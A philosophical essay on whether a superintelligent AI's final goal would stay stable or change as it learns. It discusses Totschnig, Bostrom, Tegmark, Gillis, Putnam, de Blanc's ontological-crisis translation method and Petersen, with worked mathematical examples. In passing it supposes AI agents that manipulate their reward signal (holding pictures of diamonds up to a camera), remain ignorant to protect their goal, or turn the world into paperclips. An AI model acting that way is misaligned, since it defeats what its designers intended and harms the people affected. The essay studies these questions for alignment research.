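Totschnig starts with two objections that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to their families, so a machine might too. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution and society have left most people with a jumble of motives and no final goal to change, whereas engineers can give a machine a definite one. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably right in some cases. The second objection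 is that willingness to rethink one's goals is a sign of intelligence, and that wanting to turn the universe into paperclips is a sign of madness. Bostrom answers that a machine needn't share human judgements about what is absurd.

Totschnig agrees that we shouldn't assume machines will resemble us. But he notes that human intelligence is the only kind we really know, so it is hard to say which of its features are peculiar to humans. In a 2022 post on The Ethics Blog, Pär Segerdahl suspected that Totschnig was himself projecting a human self-image onto AI by assuming that a truly intelligent machine would reconsider its goals as people do.

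### How learning could change what a goal means

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world. If it learns from experience, its understanding of the goal may change too, and he thinks it probably will. Everitt and colleagues don't rule this out. In their model, the utility function scores histories of actions and observations, and the sets of possible actions and observations are fixed. Learning can change which histories the agent expects, but the agent always knows how to score each one. Their theorem is about an agent that could replace its goal on purpose, while Totschnig has in mind an agent that finds its goal unclear.

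Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a paperclip maximizer becomes powerful enough to use up all the paper and people in the world. It has to decide whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one when there is nothing left to clip and nobody to clip it. If it decides that such objects don't count, it won't turn the universe into them. Petersen suspects that a goal stated in precise technical terms might avoid such questions, but Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong.

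This is more plausible than Villarreal's claim that all useful knowledge changes a goal, because it applies only to discoveries that raise a question the old concept left open.

The example also gives no reason to expect goals to become more complex. If the machine decides that paperclips must be usable, it adds a condition, which makes a full description of its goal longer. But it could instead decide that only shape matters and drop any mention of paper or people, making the description shorter. Totschnig says nobody can predict which answer a superintelligence would reach.

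This kind of change also doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. Totschnig argues that the thesis and the finality argument both follow from the mistaken belief that goals are entirely separate from an agent's understanding of the world. But only the finality argument requires a goal to stay the same. To refute Bostrom, Totschnig would have to show that a highly intelligent machine couldn't settle on the simpler idea.

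Totschnig expects defenders of the finality argument to reply that the machine's goal nominally remains "maximize the number of paperclips," and that designers who choose the words wisely may keep some control over what it does. He answers that humans have held a great variety of worldviews and a superhuman machine's might be stranger than any of them, so we can't know how it will come to understand the words we used. For practical purposes, he says, the machine will decide for itself what its goal is.

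Unpredictable behavior alone doesn't show that a goal has changed. Few people can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but we know its goal is to win. In Totschnig's case, we wouldn't know what the machine would count as achieving its goal, which would make it harder to control. But that uncertainty also undermines his claim that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded. If we can't predict what the machine will take "paperclip" to mean, we can't rule out that it will settle on bent pieces of wire and make as many as it can.

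Totschnig also tends to treat a goal as a written instruction that the machine has to interpret. A machine might have the final goal of doing whatever its instructions mean. It would then resemble Bostrom's agent with the sealed envelope, which keeps learning about a goal that stays the same. But a paperclip maximizer may simply want more of what it already classes as paperclips, in which case it has no reason to ask what its designers meant by their instruction. It would still face hard cases that its classification doesn't settle, but these might be rare.

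### Whether an intelligent machine would question its goal

Totschnig admits that his argument about meaning rests on a guess about how far a machine's understanding of its goal would shift, but he considers another of his arguments incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized. In an earlier paper, he considered four theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He concluded that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal whichever theory is right.

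A follower of Hume would say that the machine could understand all this and not care. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer wondering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals. Since it still wants paperclips, it asks which goal would produce more of them, and the answer will usually be the goal it already has. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal, and even excel at moral philosophy, but have no motive to change it.

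The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing machine couldn't use some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never a paperclip maximizer, because its goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. He also accepts that his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on, but he doubts that all of these conditions hold.

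Totschnig uses "goal" differently from Bostrom. A final goal, in Bostrom's sense, doesn't have to serve a further value. If a machine adopts and drops goals according to its values, Bostrom would say that those values are its final goals. Dennis imagines a machine that makes paperclips only while this serves humanity, and switches to another product once there are enough paperclips. Switching products wouldn't change its final goal, which is to serve humanity. Totschnig needs to show that an intelligent machine couldn't care about paperclips in the way this one cares about humanity.

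### Better science and the loss of old goals

The physicist Max Tegmark described a similar conflict six years before Totschnig, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He accepts that an AI with almost any goal will have reasons to improve its world model and to keep its goal, but argues that these aims can conflict, because a better world model may show that the goal was misguided, meaningless or even undefined. His example is an AI that tries to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that souls do not exist.

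Tegmark also points out that people's goals often change as they grow up and learn, and says there is no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. But children's bodies and circumstances change along with their knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in their goals is due to learning.

Tegmark's other example is contraception. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, he says, but since Darwin we have understood this "goal", and we routinely defeat it. He thinks a machine that understood itself might treat the goal its designers gave it the same way. But he also says that people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and not to the goal of their genes, so someone who uses contraception may never have wanted as many descendants as possible. The example is a good reason to worry that a machine won't adopt the goal its designers intended, but it doesn't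 show that learning would change a goal the machine already had.

Tegmark doesn't think that learning rules out all simple goals. He expects goals that refer only to physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, to remain well defined however intelligent an AI becomes. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined Tegmark's challenge alongside several others and judged them "far from conclusive", though he thought they were a reason to be cautious about predicting what an AI would want.

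The anarchist writer William Gillis (2016) goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. He agrees that the range of possible minds is enormous but thinks very few of them could do original science. Science forces a mind through ontological crises, and Gillis thinks people get through these because they have no single, rigid utility function. A person making coffee in the morning has slightly different priorities from the same person walking across campus in the evening. These "selves" react differently to a disturbing new idea, and some cope better than others. They then merge, leaving the person with somewhat different values.

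Gillis argues that if this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind capable of science must have values that can change. A machine that rigidly kept the goal of making paperclips could not make major discoveries or understand people well enough to outwit them, so we could spot it and destroy it. A machine clever enough to be dangerous would first have drifted towards another goal.

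The argument's weak point is its conditional premise. Human resilience is evidence that holding values loosely is one way to survive a change of worldview, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't work out how to express its old goal in the terms of a new theory. People can also give up a theory without giving up what they wanted. Someone in the 1700s could change their mind about what fire was and still want to keep warm.

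Everitt and colleagues offer Gillis some support. They note that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A machine might then protect its goal by remaining ignorant. But this applies only if the machine can't separate learning about the world from changing its utility function.

Even if Gillis is right, an agent's values could change without becoming more complex. Gillis suggests, for example, that they might turn into a drive to keep as many options open as possible, which is a fairly simple goal.

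### Wanting water before anyone knew what it was

In 1750, nobody knew that water was H₂O. Suppose one traveller in a desert wanted water then, and another wanted it in 1950, after learning some chemistry. Whether they wanted the same thing depends partly on what gives the word "water" its meaning.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, explores this with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid with a different chemical make-up, which he calls XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume the word meant the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they discovered the chemistry. In a passage in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam moves the story back to 1750. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings, but one was already talking about H₂O and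 the other about XYZ.

Saul Kripke developed a related view. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories*, Kripke and Putnam held that people first attach a word for a natural kind to something they perceive or describe. With names, later speakers inherit the connection even if they know little or have false beliefs about the thing named, so someone can talk about Einstein while being wrong about him.

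On this view, both travellers wanted the same stuff. The discovery that water is H₂O gave people a new way to represent their goal, but it didn't change which liquid they wanted. This is a serious challenge to Totschnig, who says that an agent's understanding of the world determines how it understands its goal, and that we define all terms using other terms. Putnam would reply that what a word refers to also depends on the world itself. An agent could then be badly wrong about the thing it wants and still want it after correcting the mistake.

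On the alternative view, a description fixes what "water" refers to. In 1750 it might have been "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills rivers". H₂O fits this description, so the goal can still survive the discovery, but XYZ would fit it too. If the traveller learns chemistry and replaces the old description with "H₂O", the goal changes, because a flask of XYZ would no longer count as success. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right. In *Natural kind terms again*, Raatikainen (2021) defends Kripke and Putnam's approach but says that many philosophers of science have remained sceptical.

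Still, we can't predict what a machine will do from a theory of what words refer to. A machine whose sensors accept any clear, drinkable liquid will fill its tanks with XYZ, whatever its word "water" means. Its designers could instead give it a sample of water and build it to seek more of whatever the sample turns out to be. That machine could learn all of chemistry and treat each discovery as information about its target. One workable design of this kind is enough for Bostrom's thesis.

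Water is also an easier case than paperclips, because chemists can find out what it is made of, and this may settle whether XYZ counts as water. No experiment on a paperclip will settle whether it has to be usable, so a machine that knew every physical fact might still have to decide whether to count unusable ones.

### Wanting something that doesn't exist

Chemists in the eighteenth century thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Later chemists explained burning by oxygen and concluded that phlogiston does not exist. Totschnig asks what we would do today if someone gave us a goal that mentioned phlogiston. We could read the goal as its authors did, but then nobody could achieve it. Or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known what we know. He compares this choice to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

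Putnam's approach helps less here, because nobody ever had a sample of phlogiston to point to. It can still make sense of some goals from the same period. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen and called it "dephlogisticated air". Someone who wanted another jar of it wanted something real, even though the name came from a false theory.

An agent can keep a goal even after it comes to think that the goal's object doesn't exist. Suppose Tegmark's soul-saving machine decides that there is only a one in a million chance that souls are real, but that if they are, filling the churches will send an extra 1,000 of them to heaven. The expected gain is 0.001 souls (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000). That is tiny, but if souls aren't real, nothing the machine does will affect its goal, so it will go on filling the churches unless it finds something with a better chance of saving souls.

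The difficulty is greater if the machine decides that the idea of a soul makes no sense, or if its new world model can't express the idea. Its utility function then couldn't score the outcomes the machine now considers possible. The machine might treat them all as equally good, or it might find a replacement goal. A machine that wanted phlogiston could start to maximize oxygen, or fuel, or fire. Each replacement would change the content of its goal, but wouldn't obviously make the goal more complex. The old goal doesn't determine which replacement to choose, so the machine needs some further rule, which Peter de Blanc tries to provide in his mathematical treatment of ontological crises.

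## Mathematical models of carrying a goal into a new world model

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Bostrom cites in his note on transposing goals, describes a way to translate a utility function from an old world model into a new one. One of de Blanc's examples is a machine built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine starts with a classical model of physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model, the new model's basic entities may not include atoms, and the machine can't evaluate any situation until it has translated its goal.

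### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc considers only simple world models with a finite number of states. The agent can't observe the world's state directly. At each step it takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on that state. A table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action *x*, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The old model, *O*₀, and the new one, *O*₁, use the same actions and sensations because these belong to the agent's body.

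The translation is a map *φ* from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so *φᵢⱼ* is the probability that new state *j* counts as old state *i*. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might count as:

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i U_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

To choose *φ*, de Blanc adds a second map, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as *φ*⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse.) He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do in the new model. It could translate its current state into old terms, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The maps are good if this roundabout prediction matches the direct one, so de Blanc looks for the maps that minimize

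$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another set. It is zero when the two sets are the same. (The formula as printed has an extra map in each of the two sensation terms, which gives the tables the wrong dimensions. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

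De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so the squares have values of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the score. Its runs ended at several different maps that no small change could improve. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the ends matched the two old inner squares. The new middle square counted as the second old square with a probability of 0.503 and as the third with a probability of 0.496. The new values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

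Other goals carry over less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, its new values would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. It would prefer the middle square to either end, a preference it couldn't have had before, and its goal would take slightly longer to describe.

De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. If the agent starts on one of the four old squares, it returns there at least 85% of the time. But if it starts on the new middle square, it returns there only 28% of the time, because the old model has no middle square.

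### A smaller example

We can check a case with two old states and three new ones by hand. Suppose a machine wants a tank to be full of water. In its old model the tank is either empty (value 0) or full (value 1). One button always fills the tank and another always drains it, and a sensor reads "dry" or "wet". The machine then learns that there are two kinds of water, ordinary and heavy, and that the "fill" button leaves the tank full of one or the other with equal probability. In its new model the tank is empty, full of ordinary water or full of heavy water. The transition tables are

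$$T_0^{\text{fill}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad T_0^{\text{drain}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad T_1^{\text{fill}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad T_1^{\text{drain}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the best maps are

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

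Suppose the tank is full of heavy water and the machine presses "fill". The map *φ* translates the state as "full", the old model predicts "full" again, and *ψ* translates this as a half chance of each kind of water, which is what the new model predicts. Every other comparison also matches, so the score is zero, the best possible. The new values are

$$(0,\ 1)\,\phi=(0,\ 1,\ 1)$$

The machine now stores three values instead of two, but its goal is still a full tank, whichever kind of water is in it.

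A different map might treat heavy water as half "full" and half "empty", giving heavy water a value of 0.5. The old model would then predict a wet reading from heavy water only half the time, while the new model always predicts one. That mismatch alone adds log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit to the score, so de Blanc's method rejects this map. The method compares only predictions, so it can't account for the possibility that the machine's makers might have wanted water to drink.

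### When the map is ambiguous or poor

Sometimes more than one map is best. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a closed box to be heads up. Its only action is to turn the coin over, and it never sees the result. If it adopts a new model with the same structure, it can match heads with heads or heads with tails, and both maps get a perfect score. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore how the states are labelled, so his method can't break the tie. An agent that picked the wrong map would start wanting tails, which is the opposite of its original goal but exactly as simple.

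The method can also fail to rank maps at all. Suppose the agent had thought the corridor had only two squares, a left end and a right end, and then discovered a third between them. In the new model, the agent sees neither end when it stands in the middle, but the old model gives that sensation a probability of zero, so every map has an infinitely bad score. An engineer could fix this by giving every sensation some small probability in the old model.

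One critic thought the agent shouldn't need to construct the map, because the evidence that leads a scientist to adopt a new theory usually shows how the old and new concepts are related. For example, special relativity came with rules for combining velocities. Such evidence makes the map easier to construct in many cases, but it doesn't help when the new theory leaves open a question about the goal.

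The same critic raised a more serious objection, using the example of an agent that thinks the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position by its number. The agent then discovers that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99, and the map from new positions to old ones drops the last digit. Positions 20 to 29 all get a value of 2, and the value jumps to 3 at position 30. The agent might prefer a value that rises by 0.1 with each step, but its old goal doesn't determine which version is right. The critic suggested choosing among the possible utility functions with "meta-preferences", such as preferences for smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. A reader replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic, so they can produce gradual changes in value, as they did in the corridor. That is true, but his formula doesn't guarantee gradual changes. An agent with a meta-preference for simplicity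 would have a reason to keep its goal simple through every change of model.

Other readers asked why de Blanc chose this measure of difference, and one thought it was too early to look for algorithms when so many philosophical questions were open. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that there are several problems here, which need different solutions. In some cases the new model is just more detailed. In others the old and new concepts are incommensurable, or the goal is about something that doesn't exist, as when someone asks a machine to find a sister they don't have. De Blanc's formula would still pick whichever map made the predictions match best, even though there is no sister for the goal to refer to.

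### Concepts that carry over to new models

More recent work asks when a concept is sure to have a counterpart in another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever variable the other uses to explain the connection between the two parts, exactly when it meets two conditions:

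- It accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that once you know it, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- You can work it out from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, two chunks that are far apart are nearly independent. So if the quantum model in de Blanc's temperature machine fully explains what distant chunks of gas have in common, it contains the information needed to work out the temperature, even if atoms don't appear in it.

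The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, recording whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Their theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

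Eisenstat published a related theory, called condensation, in 2025. *Elementary condensation*, an introduction to the theory, gives its main claim as roughly that any two agents who divide up their data well enough will agree on what its concepts are. *Research directions in condensation* proposes ways to extend the theory.

These results make it less likely that learning will destroy a goal that refers to a robust feature of the world. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that variables like temperature don't always exist, and nobody has shown that "paperclip" meets their conditions. Even when a concept carries over, the function that recovers it might be long or slow to compute.

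Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a simpler condition. They study how an AI could learn what people value from feedback based on mistaken beliefs, but their mathematics also applies to an agent's own old and new concepts. They treat an ontology as a list of features and the value of an outcome as a weighted sum of those features. If each old feature is a weighted sum of new ones, the new ontology can express every goal the old one could. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and then learns to distinguish steel clips from plastic ones. It can value each clip of either kind at 1, so a pile of three steel clips and two plastic ones is still worth 5.

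They also show how a value can remain undetermined. In one example, a person rates pieces of code but doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. Their ratings fit equally well with their not caring about security flaws and with their liking them. The ambiguity disappears if they also rate a piece of code in which they do notice the flaw. An agent that discovers a new feature of the world may be in a similar position, but it might have nobody to ask.

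Economists often assume that preferences stay fixed as people discover new possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the list of possible states from the actions a person could take and the consequences they know about. With two actions and two consequences there are four states (2²), since each action could lead to either consequence. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine (3²). Under their axiom of "invariant risk preferences", the ranking of lotteries over consequences doesn't depend on which actions are under consideration. This is still one of the key axioms in the field, according to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025).

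One of Karni and Vierø's examples is syphilis, which Europeans learned after Columbus's voyages could result from sex. People might have changed their behaviour without changing how they ranked the consequences they already knew. But they had to decide how bad syphilis was compared with everything else, which they couldn't work out from their old ranking. The axiom shows that growing knowledge is consistent with stable preferences, but it doesn't give an agent any reason to obey it.

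### Never abandoning the old vocabulary

Designers could avoid translation by stating the agent's beliefs and goal in the same vocabulary and never letting it use another. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on AI alignment, explores this with a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its makers know about atoms but not nuclear physics, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

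The machine is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than any real computer. Standard AIXI considers every program that could produce its sensations. This variant, "AIXI-atomic", considers only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera.

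AIXI-atomic could still predict its sensations well. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) sets out the invariance theorem, a standard result that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed amount. Classical atoms can form a general-purpose computer, so the same reasoning applies to theories written in terms of atoms. If a simulator of quantum physics takes 10,000 bits to specify in those terms, every quantum theory will be at most about 10,000 bits longer than it needs to be, however much the machine learns.

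The consequences are much worse for AIXI-atomic's makers. The agent treats the carbon in our universe as data in a simulation, so it tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the giant computer. Nobody knows what it would do as a result. Like Tegmark's soul-saving machine, it would be acting on the small chance that its goal still applied to something.

AIXI-atomic's goal stays as simple as it was at the start, and all the extra complexity goes into its world model. This counts against the claim that learning always makes a goal more complex. A defender of that claim could reply that the machine isn't very intelligent, since it is so wrong about what the universe is made of. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense depends on how well the machine predicts and plans. It would be excellent at predicting its sensations, but it might have little idea how to affect the universe its goal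 refers to.

Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensations, as standard AIXI does by maximizing a reward signal. The list of possible sensations stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the signal, which the agent may learn to manipulate. A machine whose goal was to see diamonds could hold pictures of them in front of its camera.

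*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a more flexible agent. It has a fixed set of variables, one of which is its own utility, but it can change its mind about how they affect each other. When it sees something that none of its current theories can explain, it moves to theories that can. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. The governor has to revise his theory of what a bounty does, but he can still want fewer cobras.

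The agent can also stay wrong forever. A tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise will never see evidence against that belief unless it skips a day. The false belief doesn't make the tribe's goal any more complex.

### The cost of pointing to a concept

A goal can take more bits to encode simply because the agent knows more. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical machine whose world model contains a long list of categories, in which diamond is number 803,844. A uniform code gives each of *N* concepts a number of the same length, so pointing to one of them takes log₂ *N* bits. A machine that went from 1,024 concepts to 1,048,576 would need 20 bits instead of 10 to point to diamond, even if it ranked every outcome as before.

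A different code removes this growth. The machine could use "0" for diamond, and "1" followed by a number for everything else. Diamond then takes one bit however many concepts there are, and each of the others takes 11 bits in the smaller model and 21 in the larger one. This is an instance of a general inequality that Hu gives:

$$K(x)\le -\log_2 P(x)+K(P)+\text{small terms}$$

*K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and *P* is any probability distribution a computer can calculate. You can describe something by describing *P* and then using a code that gives shorter names to more probable items. Diamond has a probability of 1/1,024 under the uniform code and 1/2 under the other. An agent that refers to its goal in every decision has a good reason to give that goal a short name, just as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E.

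The machine can't give every concept a short name, because there are only two one-bit strings and four two-bit strings. A goal picked at random from everything an agent could think of would usually take more bits to describe if the agent could think of more. So the commenter who told Villarreal that goals take more bits on average in a bigger world model was right. But that average is over possible goals, and it doesn't mean that the description of an agent's existing goal gets longer as the agent learns.

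### A limit on the cost of keeping a goal

The new model may not contain the old concept at all, in which case the agent has nothing to point to. It can still describe its old goal in three steps:

1. Reconstruct the old model, using the new one where it helps.
2. State the old utility function in terms of the old model.
3. State the map from new states to old ones, and apply it.

Joining the shortest programs for these steps gives a program for the translated goal. It may not be the shortest such program, but the shortest can't be any longer. Writing *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*, we get

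$$K(U_1\mid O_1)\le K(U_0\mid O_0)+K(O_0\mid O_1)+K(\phi\mid O_0,O_1)+c$$

where *c* is the length of the instructions for joining the programs and doesn't depend on the models. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the standard results behind this: describing two things together takes no more bits than describing them separately, and transforming something adds at most the length of the program that transforms it, in both cases up to a constant. In the version of complexity used in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the small terms can grow, but only with the logarithm of the lengths involved.

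Reconstructing the old model takes at most as many bits as describing it from scratch, plus another constant, and the old model doesn't grow. The map needn't take many bits either. If a procedure like de Blanc's can compute it from the two models and always gives a single answer, the agent needs to store only the procedure. Suppose the old goal takes 50 bits, the old model 5,000 and the procedure 2,000. The translated goal then takes at most 7,050 bits plus the constants, whether the new model is a million bits long or a trillion.

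So a goal doesn't have to keep getting more complex as an agent learns, provided the agent can translate it with a procedure of fixed length. The inequality gives only an upper limit, which in this case allows growth from 50 bits to about 7,050. The translated goal could also be shorter than the original. Suppose a machine's goal is to ring a bell at 1,000 listed times, and it then learns that these are exactly the times of high tide at a certain port. It can replace the list with a reference to the tides without changing when it rings the bell.

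A version of the objection could succeed because of the term for the map. *Ontology identification* asks whether a diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons should count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. The machine's old goal doesn't determine the answer. If greater knowledge raises 1,000 such questions and the machine answers each one at random, it has to store its answers. At least 99.9% of the possible patterns of 1,000 yes-or-no answers take 990 bits or more to describe, by a counting argument that Hu gives. Another 1,000 questions would make the goal grow again.

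But the machine could settle many of these questions with one rule, such as counting every atom with six protons as carbon, and would then need to store only that rule. Learning may raise more and more questions about what a goal covers, but the goal grows without limit only if the answers don't follow a pattern the agent can describe briefly. That depends on how the agent settles such questions, which the inequality doesn't specify.

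Description length also leaves out the time it takes to evaluate a goal. A short program can count the diamond in a model by checking every pair of atoms for a bond, but it has to check 499,500 pairs for 1,000 atoms and about 500 billion for a million. Hu describes a similar trade-off in communication, where a shorter message about a concept leaves the receiver with more work.

A real machine would therefore have to estimate how much diamond there was, and its methods might become very complicated as it learned. That wouldn't make its final goal more complex, because it would drop any of these methods for a more accurate one that used no more resources. If even the best estimates used more resources than part of the goal was worth, Bostrom's exception would apply and the machine might delete that part.

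## Whether a simple and precise goal escapes reinterpretation

Some people who think learning changes most goals make an exception for very simple ones, because a goal that left no questions open would give an agent nothing to decide about it as it learned. For example, "Count the grains of sand on this island" seems to need no interpretation, however much the agent learns about sand. The exception matters because Bostrom's own examples are goals of this kind.

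In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) plays devil's advocate against Bostrom and argues that a superintelligence might turn out to be ethical without anyone having made it so. His argument works only if the machine has to learn what its goal is, and he himself raises the problem that a simple and precise goal might escape reinterpretation.

### From vague goals to ethics

Petersen thinks the goal of maximizing paperclips is much less definite than it sounds. It leaves open whether staples count, or C-clamps, clips too flimsy to use, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. The question that matters most to people, which Totschnig borrowed, is whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Showing the machine a sample wouldn't settle any of this, because the sample has a history and dust on its surface as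 well as a shape, and the machine would have to determine which of these features to copy.

No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine must learn its goal. But learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard looks like the machine's real final goal. He calls this Hume's dilemma. He responds with specificationism, the view that people can reason about their ends by making vague ones more specific. The standard is then coherence, or how well all of an agent's beliefs and desires fit together. For example, a machine can't coherently plan to make clips from a material it believes doesn't exist. Petersen considers coherence too formal to be a goal itself.

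Petersen thinks coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen discusses Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. To get her way, she would have to hire thugs to drag her later self to the hospital.

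Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between a program's future self and its descendant, since a program can copy and rewrite itself. A paperclip maximizer will see its successors as carrying on its goals, and he thinks it will also see itself as carrying on the goals of its designers. It can guess why people want paperclips, so it will settle on making useful ones. But the designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine will look for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

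The appeal to coherence is open to doubt because so many goals are coherent. A machine's beliefs and desires can fit together perfectly whether or not it counts a 20-nanometre clip as a paperclip. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, and mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The example of Hortense doesn't help much here, because her problem is that her goals change twice a week, while the paperclip maximizer's goal stays the same.

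The step from successors back to designers is even weaker. Goal-content integrity gives a machine a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, but not to adopt its designers' goals, since doing so wouldn't produce more paperclips. The step might also apply too broadly, since it seems to imply that people should adopt the "goal" of the evolution that produced them. Yet Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, denies that reproduction is our one true final goal. He could reply that evolution isn't an agent, so it has no goals to inherit.

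Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary contains five claims that he thinks Bostrom should accept and one of his own. If the six claims were independent and each was 82% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 30% (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). Someone could therefore find every claim plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false.

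### Petersen's exception

None of this applies to a machine that doesn't have to learn its goal. At the end of the 2016 paper, Petersen imagines specifying a paperclip by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, with a tolerance for each, but not specifying how to make one. He says we would still be in serious trouble if the goal of maximizing the number of these objects were enough to get a superintelligence started.

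The specification answers his earlier questions. Staples and C-clamps don't count because they have the wrong shape, 20-nanometre clips because they are too small, and simulated clips because they aren't made of any alloy. A clip still counts when there is no paper left to hold, because the specification doesn't include holding paper.

Petersen is "at least a bit inclined" to think that a superintelligence couldn't have such a simple goal, and gives several tentative reasons. A goal might get part of its content from the possible means to it, in which case an agent with a vast range of means would have a complex goal. This resembles Villarreal's argument and has the same weakness, since it counts the means to a goal as part of the goal. Petersen also suggests that a simple goal might not be enough to support genuine mental processes. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires only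 skill at prediction and planning.

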